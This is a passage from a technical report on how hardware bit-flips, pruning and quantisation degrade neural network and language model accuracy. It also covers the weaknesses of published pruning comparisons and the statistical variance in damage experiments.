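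Ko and colleagues ran 100 trials at each error rate, corrupting both the weights and the intermediate values that the network computes. The image classifier ResNet-50 was essentially unharmed up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, but by 10⁻⁷ most runs had almost no accuracy left. The language model Llama-3.1-8B was noticeably worse at 10⁻¹⁰, and every trial was at chance by 10⁻⁹. Qin's digit network tolerated an error rate about a hundred million times higher than the rate at which Llama began to lose accuracy.

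Nearly all of this fragility comes from the exponent. When Ko and colleagues corrupted one bit position at a time in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, errors in the sign and fraction did little harm below a rate of 10⁻⁵, but errors in the top exponent bit could break the model at 10⁻¹². Each trial involves about 157 billion values, so a rate of 10⁻¹¹ flips that bit roughly 1.5 times per trial. At that rate, accuracy fell nearly to chance in 10 of 100 trials. At 10⁻¹², with 0.15 flips per trial, one trial in 100 failed. Both results suggest that about one in 15 of these flips is catastrophic, although the second rests on a single failure.

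Ko and colleagues think language models are more fragile than image classifiers because their architecture passes an extreme value on from layer to layer. That is plausible, but size probably contributes too. At the same error rate per bit, a larger network has more flips, and for Llama-3.2-1B even a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ produces about 250 flips per trial. Plotting accuracy against the number of flips as well as the rate would help separate the two explanations.

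Like Qin's check bit, their remedy doesn't try to restore the exact number. It uses the chip's spare bits to protect a short code for each value's range, and replaces a badly corrupted value with a typical one from that range. With this protection, Llama-3.2-1B ran reliably up to a rate of 10⁻⁶, whereas most unprotected runs had collapsed by 10⁻⁹.

An error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. Ko and colleagues describe a common defect in memory chips that corrupts up to 32 neighbouring bits, but their accuracy tests flip single bits at random positions. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested a small cluster of two flipped bits in the same weight of a Phi language model. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 61.92, compared with 63.97 for a single flip.

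The size of the errors matters too. *ReaLM* (2025) compared rare large errors with frequent small ones that added up to the same total. Some parts of a language model tolerated both extremes, which implies that the harm was greatest in between. More sensitive parts failed after even a few large errors. Two faulty chips with the same error rate, or the same total error, can therefore damage the same model by different amounts.

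### Average faults and worst-case faults

A company that ships thousands of devices has to worry about the worst one, whereas researchers looking for a withheld ability can use the best of many damaged copies. An average curve gives little information about that worst device. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, give an example with two very simple networks, to which this report adds the numbers. The first network outputs the average of 1,000 units, each with a value of 1. The second outputs a copy of one unit, and its other 999 units do nothing. Each unit fails with a probability of 0.001.

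| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of output | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Loss from the worst single failure | 0.1% | 100% |

The average curves of these two networks are identical, and both are gentle. But a single well-placed fault destroys the second network.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define fault tolerance with two numbers, ε and δ. A network passes if the probability that faults raise its loss by ε or more is at most δ. They had in mind neuromorphic chips, where each unit is a physical component that can fail. Their mathematical guarantees assume rare, independent failures in wide layers whose neighbouring units do similar work. The second network does not meet the last assumption.

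A damaged language model can look safe on average but fail badly in some runs. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 0.0003. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A model guessing evenly among 100 words would have a perplexity of 100. In most of the 500 runs, perplexity stayed near normal, but in 26 runs (5.2%) it passed 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. That one run adds about 13 to the mean of all 500. The median would not reflect these failures, so the share of runs that fail is the useful figure. An experimenter who did only 40 runs, as Qin did, would see no failures about 12% of the time.

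The same researchers then searched for and found single bits that could cause such a failure alone. An attacker who can choose which bits to corrupt doesn't have to rely on chance. *SANAI* (2026) describes earlier work in which a search found a few weights whose corruption made a language model collapse. Random tests can easily miss such rare combinations.

*SANAI* also contains a random test that was too severe to rank the unprotected models by accuracy, because all of them were at chance at every error rate from 1% up. Their perplexity still differed, hitting the test's ceiling of one million for models with fewer than three billion weights and ranging from about 100 to 100,000 for larger ones.

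### What compression damages depends on the test

Engineers deliberately damage a language model when they compress it. They can prune single weights, remove whole layers, or quantise the model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. All three methods tend to look fairly harmless on multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

In *UniComp* (2026), the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 83.66% of its knowledge score but only 40.15% of its reasoning score after pruning with Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives. Minitron-Depth, another compressed version, kept 92.25% of the knowledge score and 46.96% of the reasoning score. Quantisation did consistently better than the other methods, though it also lowered LLaMA's accuracy somewhat on hard reasoning and multilingual tasks.

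Part of the gap between knowledge and reasoning may come from guessing, which helps on multiple-choice questions but hardly at all on open-ended mathematics. If the model's baseline on four-option questions were 65%, correcting for chance would lower a retention of 84% to 74%. That is still far above 40%, so guessing can't explain most of the difference.

Accuracy differs more sharply between tasks when layers are removed. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, starting with those that changed their input least. Accuracy declined gradually on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On AIME24, 30 competition problems that require thousands of words of reasoning, it collapsed after one layer was removed and was near zero once 10% were gone.

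Exactly where that collapse happens is uncertain. In another of their experiments, which varied how much reasoning the model could write, Qwen3-8B still benefited from writing more with one layer missing, and the breakdown came at two or three missing layers. With 30 problems, each one changes the score by 3.3 points. The contrast with MMLU is much larger than that, so it probably holds whichever experiment is right.

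Wang and colleagues found that the damaged models often repeated themselves. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word fragments at least ten times. Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of its answers before damage, 40% after one layer was removed and 100% after two were removed. Retraining on 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but left accuracy well below the original, especially when the model could write long answers.

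The number of missing layers is also only a rough measure of severity, because removing a single layer can do very different amounts of damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports tests that removed one layer at a time from three language models. Some removals sharply reduced performance in mathematics or programming, and the layers responsible differed between models and between tasks.

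### How a smooth change becomes a cliff

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but accuracy registers only which one comes out on top.

Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. The model answers correctly when the margin is above zero, and a margin of 2 means the right answer has a probability of 88%. Suppose also that the margins average 2 across the test questions, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each step of damage lowers every margin by 0.4.

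| Damage steps | Average margin | Probability of the right answer at that margin | Accuracy, one choice | Accuracy, ten choices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 83% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 77% | 99% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 69% | 95% | 57% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 79% | 9% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

The probability falls by 5 to 10 points at every step. Accuracy on a single choice falls by about 5 points over the first three steps combined, then by 29 points in the fifth step alone. If a problem requires ten correct choices in a row, the sharp drop comes earlier, with 48 points lost in the fourth step. This may partly explain why long reasoning fails before multiple choice, although a real model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

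The cliff is steep because the questions have similar margins and the damage pushes them all the same way. If the margins had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, accuracy on a single choice would start at 84% and lose only about 5 to 8 points per step. However, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that compression moved narrow margins up about as often as down. If the shifts are random with a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a margin of 2 survives 98% of the time; with a standard deviation of 2, this falls to 84%. Accuracy on single choices therefore declines gently. But ten such choices in a row all survive only 79% and 18% of the time, so accuracy on the long test still falls steeply.

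Plotting a quantised model's accuracy against its bit width makes the loss look more sudden, because each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error. If the error is 1 unit at 8 bits, it is about 32 units at 3 bits and 64 at 2 bits, so going from 3 bits to 2 adds more error than going from 8 to 3.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-focused language models on tasks that involve using software tools. At 8 bits they scored between 0.194 and 0.806, and their curves had different shapes, but all three fell abruptly between 3 bits and 2. One model scored highest at 5 bits, but the researchers declined to call this a peak because none of the differences between scores at 3 bits and above was statistically significant.

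The bit width at which accuracy drops sharply depends on the rounding method. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, used a simple method and found small losses at 4 bits and large ones at 3. At 3 bits, the losses also grew with the number of weights that shared a scale. A setting of 3 bits that is safe with one rounding method may therefore not be safe with another.

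Once accuracy has collapsed, it no longer reflects further damage. Cheng and colleagues pruned four language models to between 80% and 60% of their weights, and 17 of the 36 accuracies they measured were 3% or lower. Over the same range, Gemma 3 1B's loss on question answering rose from 3.4 to 10.1, equivalent to perplexity rising from about 30 to about 24,000. Loss is therefore the better measure for comparing badly damaged models, even though models with 3% accuracy are useless.

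### Changed answers behind a level accuracy

Before the cliff, many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy barely moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that quantisation makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, in nearly equal numbers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation spoils 50 of these answers and corrects 45 others. Accuracy drops by only half a percentage point, but at least 95 answers have changed, which is a large difference for somebody who has built a product around the old ones.

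Most of the changes occur where the model's top answer scored only slightly higher than the next. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation did the most harm to answers that the full model already gave with low confidence.

Engineers can estimate the share of changed choices from the probabilities. Let p be the original model's probability for each possible next word and q the compressed model's. There are two common measures of the distance between them, each averaged over all positions in a text:

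- Total variation: ½ Σ |p − q|
- KL divergence: Σ p × ln(p/q)

A language model might give three possible next words probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. If compression changes them to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, total variation is 0.05, KL divergence is 0.005 and the top word stays the same. If it changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, total variation doubles to 0.10, KL divergence quadruples to 0.021 and the top word changes.

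Felicio compared total variation and KL divergence with the share of top words that changed in 802 compressed or otherwise damaged copies of 19 language models. The share was close to total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29, so a total variation of 0.03 means that about 3% of the top words have changed. The conversion from KL divergence to this share varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, KL divergence ranked the copy with more changed top words as the better one 11% of the time, compared with 1% for total variation.

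*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed at baseline while KL divergence was below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as divergence grew. By Felicio's conversions, a divergence of 0.01 means that 1.3% to 5.7% of choices have changed. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and texts, but it suggests that a model with no measurable loss of accuracy can still choose a different word every few dozen words.

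Some uses of language models depend more on how often two models agree than on accuracy. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and a large one keeps those it would have produced itself, which saves time only if the two usually agree. In Felicio's tests, total variation predicted the acceptance rate (the share of drafted words kept) with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%.

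But the number of changed choices doesn't show how each change affects accuracy, so engineers who care about correct answers still have to test for them. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence on school mathematics (0.10) and changed nearly the same share of words. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8.

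### Compressed models that trade places

The ability that compression damages most varies between families of language models. Cheng and colleagues found this when they measured the loss of twelve models in mathematics, programming and question answering after mild pruning and after 4-bit quantisation. In a closer study of Pythia models, the loss in mathematics and programming rose along a shared curve as pruning got heavier, while question answering improved at some levels of pruning and got worse at others.

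They explain this by splitting the change in loss into two parts:

change in loss = g · Δw + C × m^η

Here g is the slope of the loss for one ability at the original weights, Δw is the change that pruning makes to the weights, and m measures how much of what that ability relies on has gone. C and η are fitted numbers, with η between about 1.2 and 2.2. The second part always raises the loss, but the first can be negative when pruning happens to move the weights in a helpful direction. Suppose the first part is −0.2m and the second is m². The loss then falls by 0.01 at m = 0.1, returns to its original value at m = 0.2 and is 0.15 higher at m = 0.5. Because the slope differs between abilities, one can improve while another gets worse.

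Calculating the two parts requires the pruned model, so the formula can explain the curves but not predict them. For prediction, Cheng and colleagues conclude that mathematics and programming can share one type of curve, scaled to the model, but that question answering needs separate treatment. A test of one ability is therefore a poor guide to how pruning affects the others.

Hardware faults can also change which of two versions of the same model is more accurate. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) flips bits in language models with one-bit weights, comparing versions that differ in the precision of their activations, the values that units pass to one another. A flip can only reverse the sign of a one-bit weight, and these models withstood error rates of a few percent, which would be far too high for BF16.

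In the model BIT, more precise activations gave higher accuracy at error rates below 0.02. But as the error rate rose from 0 to 0.1, accuracy fell by 12% with 8-bit activations, 7% with 4-bit and 3.7% with 1-bit. In a second model, BinaryBERT, accuracy at an error rate of 0.1 was 50% with 8-bit activations, which is chance on that test, and 66% with 4-bit. The researchers reason that the same flipped weight causes a larger change when the values it multiplies have a wider range, and conclude that less precise activations make a model more dependable.

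That conclusion is about how much accuracy each version loses. For memory that gets 1% of its bits wrong, the 8-bit version of BIT is still the better choice because it is more accurate at that rate. The less precise versions become attractive only when the error rate is several times higher or can't be guaranteed to stay low. The crossing point is uncertain because each error rate was tested with five damage draws.

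## Surveys of published pruning comparisons

Engineers can choose from dozens of published pruning methods, many of which are claimed to do less harm than earlier ones. Researchers who tried to check these claims by putting the published accuracy curves side by side found that few of the curves were comparable. Controlled tests then showed that the best method can change with the network, the amount of pruning, the quantity on the horizontal axis and the retraining.

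### What 81 papers had in common

For *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 79 pruning papers published since 2010 and two older classics. They started with widely cited papers and recent conference proceedings, then added any pruning paper that one already in the collection claimed to compare with, so their record of which papers compared with which is complete apart from oversights.

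The papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, in 195 combinations of dataset and architecture. The most common combination, the network VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Dozens of methods had never appeared in another paper's comparison.

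Blalock and colleagues then looked at the four most common combinations, leaving out MNIST because it is too easy. Only 37 papers reported any results on them, and only one set of results included standard deviations. Most of the papers gave a single point for each curve, which isn't enough to show whether two curves cross. Risse and colleagues found the same weakness in papers on adversarial robustness.

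Even the terms and measurements were inconsistent across papers. "Percent pruned" meant the share of weights removed in some papers and the share remaining in others. A network with 80% sparsity had a compression ratio of 5 in some papers and 0.8 in others. Three papers gave the number of operations AlexNet needs to classify an image as 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion. "VGG-16" often meant a custom version with smaller or missing layers.

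These counts are good evidence of how researchers make comparisons, but they can't show which method is best. Blalock and colleagues tried to adjust for different baselines by rescaling the results as if every paper had started from the same network. On the resulting plots, newer methods did not consistently beat older ones. That could mean the field had made little progress, or that differences between the experiments hid its progress.

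The second explanation is a serious possibility. Several papers reported pruning the smallest weights of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with different code, schedules and retraining. Their results varied nearly as much as results from entirely different methods.

The literature repeatedly shows that pruning can make a network much smaller with little or no loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat random pruning when they remove a large share of the weights. The results also suggest that switching to a better architecture usually helps more than pruning a worse one.

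### Rankings that changed in controlled tests

Blalock and colleagues wrote a software library, ShrinkBench, to compare pruning methods under equal conditions. They used it to prune more than 800 networks, retraining each one afterwards. They tested random pruning, magnitude pruning and gradient pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest |weight × gradient|. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, the same as a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.1.

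Magnitude and gradient pruning each came in two versions. Global pruning removes the lowest-ranked weights across the whole network, while layerwise pruning removes the lowest-ranked weights within each layer.

On CIFAR-10, global gradient pruning did better than global magnitude pruning in the CIFAR-VGG network at low compression ratios but worse at high ones. Anyone who tested only ratios below 10 could have concluded that global gradient pruning was the best method. Rankings also changed between networks, with global gradient pruning consistently better than layerwise magnitude pruning on CIFAR-VGG and consistently worse on ResNet-56.

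The horizontal axis also changed the result. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, global methods were more accurate at a given model size, but layerwise methods were more accurate at a given theoretical speed-up, which is the original number of operations divided by the number left. The two axes disagree because a convolutional network uses some weights far more often than others. An invented network with two layers shows how:

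| | First layer | Second layer | Compression ratio | Theoretical speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,000 | 90,000 | | |
| Uses of each weight per image | 1,000 | 100 | | |
| Weights left by global pruning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Weights left by layerwise pruning | 2,000 | 18,000 | 5 | 5 |

Here the smallest weights are all in the second layer, so global pruning spares the first layer, which performs most of the operations. Both pruned networks are the same size, but the layerwise one needs about a third as many operations. Global pruning would have to remove many more weights to match that count, and would probably lose accuracy. The better method could therefore depend on whether memory or time is more limited.

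Chance also affected the results. At a compression ratio of 16, close to the drop-off point, two runs of global gradient pruning on CIFAR-VGG ended with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.61. The method calculated its gradients from one small batch of training images, and a different batch led it to remove different weights, so an experimenter who ran it once could have published either accuracy.

### The starting-model confound

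Many researchers start from their own trained network and report how much accuracy it loses, expecting the subtraction to cancel any difference in baseline. Blalock and colleagues tested whether it does:

1. They trained two ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10, one with a learning rate of 0.001 (Weights A) and one with 0.0001 (Weights B).
2. They pruned both networks with global and with layerwise magnitude pruning, keeping everything else the same.
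3. With Weights A, the two methods gave similar accuracy. With Weights B, global pruning was more accurate at high compression.
4. They then compared across networks, as a reader of two separate papers would. Measured by change in accuracy, layerwise pruning of Weights B seemed to beat global pruning of Weights A, although layerwise pruning never won when both methods started from the same network.

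Invented accuracies at one compression ratio show why the subtraction fails:

| Starting network | Before pruning | After global pruning | After layerwise pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 94% | 84% (10 points lost) | 84% (10 points lost) |
| Weights B | 91% | 86% (5 points lost) | 84% (7 points lost) |

Suppose one paper reports global pruning of Weights A and another reports layerwise pruning of Weights B. Accuracy falls by 10 points with global pruning and 7 with layerwise, which wrongly suggests that layerwise pruning is better. Comparing the percentage of accuracy retained, 89% for global and 92% for layerwise, leads to the same mistake. Both measures adjust for starting accuracy but not for how quickly accuracy falls, and Weights B loses accuracy more slowly than Weights A under either method.

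One pair of networks is enough to prove that this bias can occur, but not to show how large it usually is. The experiment is also relevant to anyone comparing networks instead of pruning methods. They want to measure the difference between Weights A and Weights B, so they need to use the same pruning method on both.

### Recommendations for a fair comparison

Blalock and colleagues recommend that researchers:

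- state the exact architecture, dataset and metrics
- test at least three combinations of dataset and architecture, including large modern ones and not counting MNIST
- report both compression ratio and theoretical speed-up, and give the same measurements for the unpruned network
- plot the whole curve beside those of competing methods, with at least five compression ratios, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32
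- run the experiment several times and report means and standard deviations
- use the same code for every method, as far as possible.

Their checklist also includes reporting raw accuracy at every point and compressing heavily enough to cause a substantial loss. Another useful item is a control that randomly prunes the same share of each layer as the new method does. If the new method does no better than this control, its advantage comes from how much it removes from each layer, not from which weights it removes.

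The five suggested ratios correspond to sparsities of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%. This range suits compression but would miss any effects of light damage. The ratios are also too far apart to locate the point where two accuracy curves cross. If they crossed near a ratio of 10, the results would show only that one curve was higher at 8 and the other at 16.

*Weight Pruning via Adaptive Sparsity Loss* (Retsinas, Goumas and colleagues, 2020) proposes another control, a narrower, unpruned network with the same number of weights as the pruned one. A network pruned from 11 million weights to 1.7 million kept its accuracy of about 78.5% on CIFAR-100, while an unpruned network of the smaller size reached only 74.9%. On CIFAR-10, narrower networks did almost as well as the full one, so a flat pruning curve there may just mean that the task needs few weights.

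### Retraining can decide the winner

In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) say that most pruning papers compare methods using the same starting network and amount of compression, but do not keep the retraining the same. To see how much this matters, they retested a simple 2017 method that removes the filters (learned pattern detectors) with the smallest total weight. The original experiments retrained the pruned network for 20 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, while Wang and colleagues used 90 passes and a starting rate of 0.01.

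With that change, the old method reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet with a pruned ResNet-50. This was higher than seven of the ten newer methods in the same part of the table, none of which had a larger speed-up. The result shows that much of the apparent progress since 2017 could have come from retraining. It doesn't prove that the old method is better, because some of the newer methods also had short retraining and might improve with more.

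A controlled test makes the effect clearer. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes for 60 passes, pruned it, and retrained it for another 60. Only the initial learning rate for retraining differed between the two columns:

| Share of filters removed from the pruned layers | Accuracy, rate 0.001 | Accuracy, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| 30% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
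| 50% | 82.9% | 83.7% |
| 70% | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 80.8% |
| 95% | 70.5% | 77.8% |

Both columns show the same pruning method, but their curves cross near 30%. If two laboratories had published the curves under different method names, readers would have concluded that one method was better for light pruning and the other for heavy pruning.

The lower learning rate did worse mostly because it trained the network more slowly. With 180 more passes, the network with 95% of the filters removed rose from 70.5% to 77.3% accuracy, close to the result for the higher rate. Wang and colleagues explain that pruning makes a network harder to train, so a heavily pruned one needs more passes or larger steps. The steep end of a damage curve measured after retraining can therefore partly reflect unfinished retraining. Giving two methods the same number of passes also doesn't guarantee a fair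 comparison, since one may leave a network that recovers more slowly.

If two pruning methods were published with different retraining settings, Wang and colleagues advise testing both methods with both sets of settings. A method that wins both times is probably better. If each wins with its own settings, they would give more weight to the combination of method and settings with the highest accuracy. That is sensible for someone choosing a network to use, but it doesn't show that the pruning method caused the higher accuracy.

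The same problem affects the question of whether pruning is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues compared pruning with training a small network from scratch. With equal total computation, pruning did better when up to 70% of filters were removed, the two were about equal at 90%, and training from scratch was ahead at 95%, by 76.7% to 75.8%. With equal numbers of passes and the best retraining rate, pruning did better at every level.

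### Harm that overall accuracy hides

Even a fair comparison of overall accuracy can miss harm to particular classes, as Zhou and colleagues found when they removed single units. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such harm systematically. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each level of sparsity, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed by more or less than the network's overall accuracy.

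| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images whose most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

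At 70% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen by less than two points, but the change in accuracy for more than a third of the classes differed from the average change. Some classes gained relative to that average and others lost, and the mean loss was much larger than the mean gain.

The smallest counts are weak evidence that compression affects some classes more than others. Hooker and colleagues called a change significant if it had a probability of 5% or less under chance alone, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as significant even if compression affected every class equally. The 58 classes for 16-bit weights and the 68 for 30% pruning are barely above that number, while the 637 for 90% pruning are far above it.

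Hooker and colleagues found that 90% pruning did more uneven harm across classes than 8-bit quantisation. They conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning and may be the better choice for sensitive uses. But 90% pruning also reduced overall accuracy much more, so the comparison doesn't show that pruning is worse at equal accuracy. The 8-bit fixed-point networks and the 30% pruned networks had the same overall accuracy, 76.46%, and in that comparison quantisation affected more classes, 119 against 68.

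They also identified the images on which the 30 compressed networks most often gave a different answer from the 30 intact ones. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the test set. They were hard even for an intact network, which scored about 40% on them, compared with 77% on the whole test set. In a study with 85 people, participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, and found several objects in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others.

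A changed answer is not always harmful, since the official label may be wrong or another answer may be equally reasonable. Storing the weights in 16 bits barely reduced accuracy but changed the most common answer on 2,019 images, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. On many of these images, the models had probably only slightly favoured the original answer, as with the answers that quantisation tends to change in language models.

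### Practice in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no recent survey like the one from 2020, so it is hard to say how much typical practice has improved, but better tools exist. In *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used a single framework to test 16 methods that remove whole units or filters, and they opened public leaderboards.

Several recent papers also correct specific faults in pruning comparisons. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives older methods the same retraining budget as its new one. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruning with training from scratch on the same total amount of text. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) averages retention across eight tasks and across sparsities from 10% to 80%, instead of picking one sparsity. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur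 Distribution* (2026) lists results from other papers but labels them as context, because the starting networks and retraining differ.

Despite these improvements, some recent papers still have the weaknesses of earlier ones. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) has no error bars and cites limited computing resources as the reason. *Projection-Free CNN Pruning via Frank-Wolfe with Momentum* (2025) leaves wider comparison with other pruning methods to future work and suggests using ShrinkBench for it. *UniComp* covers a broad range of abilities, but its main pruning tests remove 50% of the weights and so give only one point per curve.

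*AuditKIT* (2026) shows how little retention means without a baseline. On 100 yes-or-no questions, versions of a language model with 20%, 40% and 60% pruning kept 41%, 73% and 63% of the original score, which had not been saved. Because the original score can't exceed 100%, the 20% version answered at most 41% of the questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring accepted only answers that began with "yes" or "no", so the model may often have replied in the wrong form. The pruned versions were made by someone else, who may have retrained them, so the apparent recovery at 40% may not be an effect of pruning. *AuditKIT* itself warns against attributing the ratios to pruning.

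Crossings also turn up in language models. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) reports the perplexity of the small model OPT-125M after pruning with several methods, including two called SAFE and L-ADMM, on two collections of text. Lower is better, and the intact model scores about 27 on C4 and 28 on WikiText:

| Sparsity | SAFE, C4 | L-ADMM, C4 | SAFE, WikiText | L-ADMM, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
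| 50% | 30.5 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 33.0 |
| 60% | 37.5 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| 70% | 75.2 | 74.6 | 120.1 | 100.5 |
| 80% | 727 | 316 | 1,254 | 581 |

On C4, SAFE performs best up to 60% sparsity and L-ADMM performs best from 70%. On WikiText, L-ADMM performs best throughout. Few people would use a model whose perplexity had nearly tripled, so the change in the best method on C4 matters less in practice than the difference between the two datasets in which method is best at 50% and 60%.

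*Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) reports a similar case from removing attention heads, the parts of a language model that pick out relevant earlier words. One way of choosing which heads to remove gave the lowest perplexity at 10% sparsity but much worse results at higher sparsity. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) proposes as a general rule that many ways of ranking weights perform almost equally well, and that the kind of ranking that can beat the rest changes with sparsity. The evidence comes from one small vision model on CIFAR-10, so the rule is still a hypothesis.

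The differences between methods can also be tiny. In *ROSE* (2026), a new method beats the older SparseGPT by 0.14, 0.02 and 0.40 points at 30%, 40% and 50% sparsity, averaged over seven tests of an eight-billion-weight model. At 40%, SparseGPT scores higher on five of the seven tests, and the new method's average is higher only because it leads by 1.8 points on one test.

Average accuracy hides uneven harm in language models as well. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruning half the weights lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Perplexity can be just as misleading. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, showed significant losses on tasks requiring factual knowledge at only 25–30% sparsity, while perplexity hardly changed.

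Retraining may matter even more for language models than it did for image classifiers. Developers of pruning methods often assumed that adjusting large models after pruning would take too much compute, so they concentrated on choosing which weights to remove. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) shows that this choice makes a large difference when the remaining weights stay unchanged. After an adjustment step called reconstruction, the gaps between methods shrank as models got larger, and simple magnitude pruning sometimes matched or slightly beat SparseGPT. Rankings made without reconstruction are therefore a poor guide for anyone who can run that step.

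## How large a difference must be to count

Measured damage curves almost never coincide exactly, so researchers comparing two curves need to know whether the gap would appear again with new networks and new damage, and whether it is large enough to matter. These are separate questions, because a gap can be repeatable but too small to matter.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compares two small networks that search a grid for a ball. One has a memory, while the other has none but receives the number of steps taken so far. The network with a memory succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 6.0. (About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value.) The gap is probably real, but the study's plan required at least 15 points to count as an advantage of memory. Damage experiments can also find differences that are probably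 real but small. One interval from Guest and colleagues, +0.007 to +0.014 for weight scaling, excludes zero, but the difference is only about one percentage point of accuracy.

### Three sources of variation

Networks trained by the same method differ because training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the data. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained 50 networks for each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The standard deviation of accuracy within each combination ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points. Those networks were undamaged, and the spread may well be larger near the drop-off point.

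The random choice of which connections to damage also adds variation, because some connections matter more than others. In the pruning tests, one network's accuracy was 0.88 in one run and 0.61 in another only because different weights were removed.

The third source is the choice of test items. If a network's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 1,000 random images has a standard error of 1.4 points. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

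The largest source of uncertainty varies between experiments. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error from test items. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), the scores from three runs of one model had a standard deviation below half a point on all five tasks measured, and the choice of test items was the main source of uncertainty. But those runs all used the same trained model, so they don't show how much retraining would change the scores.

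### The variance of an average

Suppose an experimenter trains N networks by one method and applies K separate damage draws to each. For a fixed set of test items, the variance of the average accuracy at one severity is

Variance = σ²(networks)/N + σ²(draws)/(N × K)

Here σ(networks) is the standard deviation of the networks' true average accuracies after damage, and σ(draws) is the standard deviation between draws on one network. If these values are 0.03 and 0.06, five networks with ten draws each give a variance of 0.0009/5 + 0.0036/50 = 0.000252. The standard error is its square root, about 0.016.

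| Networks | Draws per network | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.013 |

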